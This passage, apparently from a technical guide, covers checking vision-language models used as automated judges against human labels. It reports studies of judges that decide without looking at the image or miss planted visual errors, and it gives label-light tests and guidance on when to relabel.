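In the human labels, the original model is the worst of the five. The judge with captions scores two retrained versions as worse, because it overstates the original's rate of unsupported answers by 5 points and theirs by 35 and 29. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's main text that the human labels preserve the ranking. The human labels do support the paper's central result, that matching followed by declining removes most of the unsupported answers. But the judge's scores suggest that matching alone makes the model much worse, and the human labels don't support that.

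Garbled text explains at least part of the difference. The annotators had a separate label for unreadable answers, while the judge, GPT-5.5, often counted them as unsupported. If those labels count as unsupported too, the judge's kappa rises from 0.63 to 0.84. The change also reverses the ranking of GPT-5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini, whose kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.63. Captions are a less likely cause, because GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 98% of 12,000 responses when it was given the images themselves.

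Ahmed and colleagues could find the change in ranking because they labelled responses from every version. A statistical correction for such errors also requires labels from every version.

### Judging without looking

Some failures are specific to visual judging. For example, a judge can often guess from the text alone which answer about an image people preferred. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* by removing the image. On one benchmark of paired answers, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. LLaVA-1.6-34B agreed with people slightly more often without the image.

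That result alone doesn't prove that the judge ignores images, because in many pairs the better answer may be obvious from the text. Zou and colleagues therefore separated the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more detail and explanation. GPT-4o identified that answer in each pair without seeing the image. When people had preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they had preferred the other answer, usually because the more informative one was wrong about the image, it agreed only 26.3% of the time.

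GPT-4o does worse on those pairs than random guessing, which would score 50%, so something is misleading it. In one example, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, and the other invents a name and claims that it is written on a bench. GPT-4o picks the invented name, even though it says the name isn't visible when asked the question directly. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between the two groups fell from 59 points to 45, so a preference for long answers explains only part of the bias.

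A benchmark's mix of pairs therefore determines how good this judge looks. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, which gives

0.68 × 0.853 + 0.32 × 0.263 = 0.66

If 10% of the pairs were such pairs, agreement would be 79%, and at 50% it would be 56%. A team could see the judge's agreement drop by that much if it validates the judge on models that rarely invent details and then uses it on one that does.

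Zou and colleagues reduce the bias by having the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one, and compare the originals with the merged version. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 75.8% overall and to 45.3% on the misleading pairs, which is still below chance. The method takes about twice as long. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so each newer judge may do better or worse and needs its own test.

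Judges also overlook visual faults. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted one clear error in each of a set of good answers and generated images, such as a changed colour or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that each error deserved a lower score. The collection has over 4,000 items and covers 40 kinds of error. The judges tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

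In some settings, the judges gave the faulty output the same score as the original more than half the time. They did worse on generated images than on text answers, and had particular trouble with spatial relations and small details. Comparing the original and the faulty version side by side was the most reliable method, though it still missed errors. More reasoning didn't consistently help. Sometimes a judge's explanation described the error but the score didn't change, so the explanations are worth reading before concluding that the model failed to detect the error.

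### Tests that need few or no labels

A team can run versions of these tests on its own judge.

1. **Remove the image.** Grade the validation set again with a blank image or none. If accuracy barely changes, check how many verdicts changed. A judge that is right on 66 of 100 pairs with the image and 65 without it may have changed one verdict or as many as 69.
2. **Swap the image.** Pair each instruction or answer with another item's image. Nearly every correct verdict is now "no", so the test needs almost no human labels. The replacement should come from the same setting, such as another task in the same kitchen. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, retraining nearly eliminated unsupported answers about blank images, but images from the right field that showed the wrong thing still fooled the model 24% of the time. A person should check a sample, because a swapped image occasionally fits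 the question.
3. **Plant a fault.** Take outputs that people passed, change one detail in each, and count how often the judge's score drops. Thirty examples of one kind of fault give only a rough figure (15 detections would mean somewhere between 33% and 67%), but that is enough to expose a serious blind spot.

Passing the first two tests shows that the judge uses the image. It may still miss a slipping grasp, and only the third test or ordinary human labels would reveal that error.

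### When to label again

The right sample depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the judge model | The new verdicts on the old validation set |
| A new system is much better than those in the validation set | A random sample of its outputs, plus extra rejected ones |
| A new camera, robot, task or style of prompt | Accepted and rejected outputs from the new source |
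| Developers start using the judge's score, or similar criteria, to improve a system | Outputs from before and after, compared blind |

Rerunning the judge on old items takes little effort and catches unannounced changes to a hosted model. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models partly because a team can keep a fixed copy, which avoids such changes. But the rerun can't detect a change in the outputs being judged. GenEval's grader would give the same verdicts on the 2023 images today, so it would still match people on 83% of them.

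A small sample of new outputs would have caught the problem. On 100 random Gemini images, the difference between people's pass rate and GenEval's would have had an interval of roughly 10 to 26 points. A sample of rejected images is even more informative. At the table's fixed error rates, about 12% of the grader's rejections for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would be mistakes, or 3 or 4 in a sample of 30. For Gemini, at least 21 or 22 in 30 would be mistakes. Labelling some accepted outputs also guards against the opposite error, accepting bad outputs, which is more likely with robot judges that tend to answer "success".

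Each new round of labelling should include some items from the previous one, mixed in so that annotators can't tell which are repeats. In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues had people describe the objects, colours and positions in an image before rating it, while the 2025 study asked whether the image matched the prompt. If the two groups of annotators applied different standards, comparing the two years' results couldn't separate that difference from the grader's decline. Having the new annotators relabel fifty of the old images would give a first indication of whether the standard had changed.
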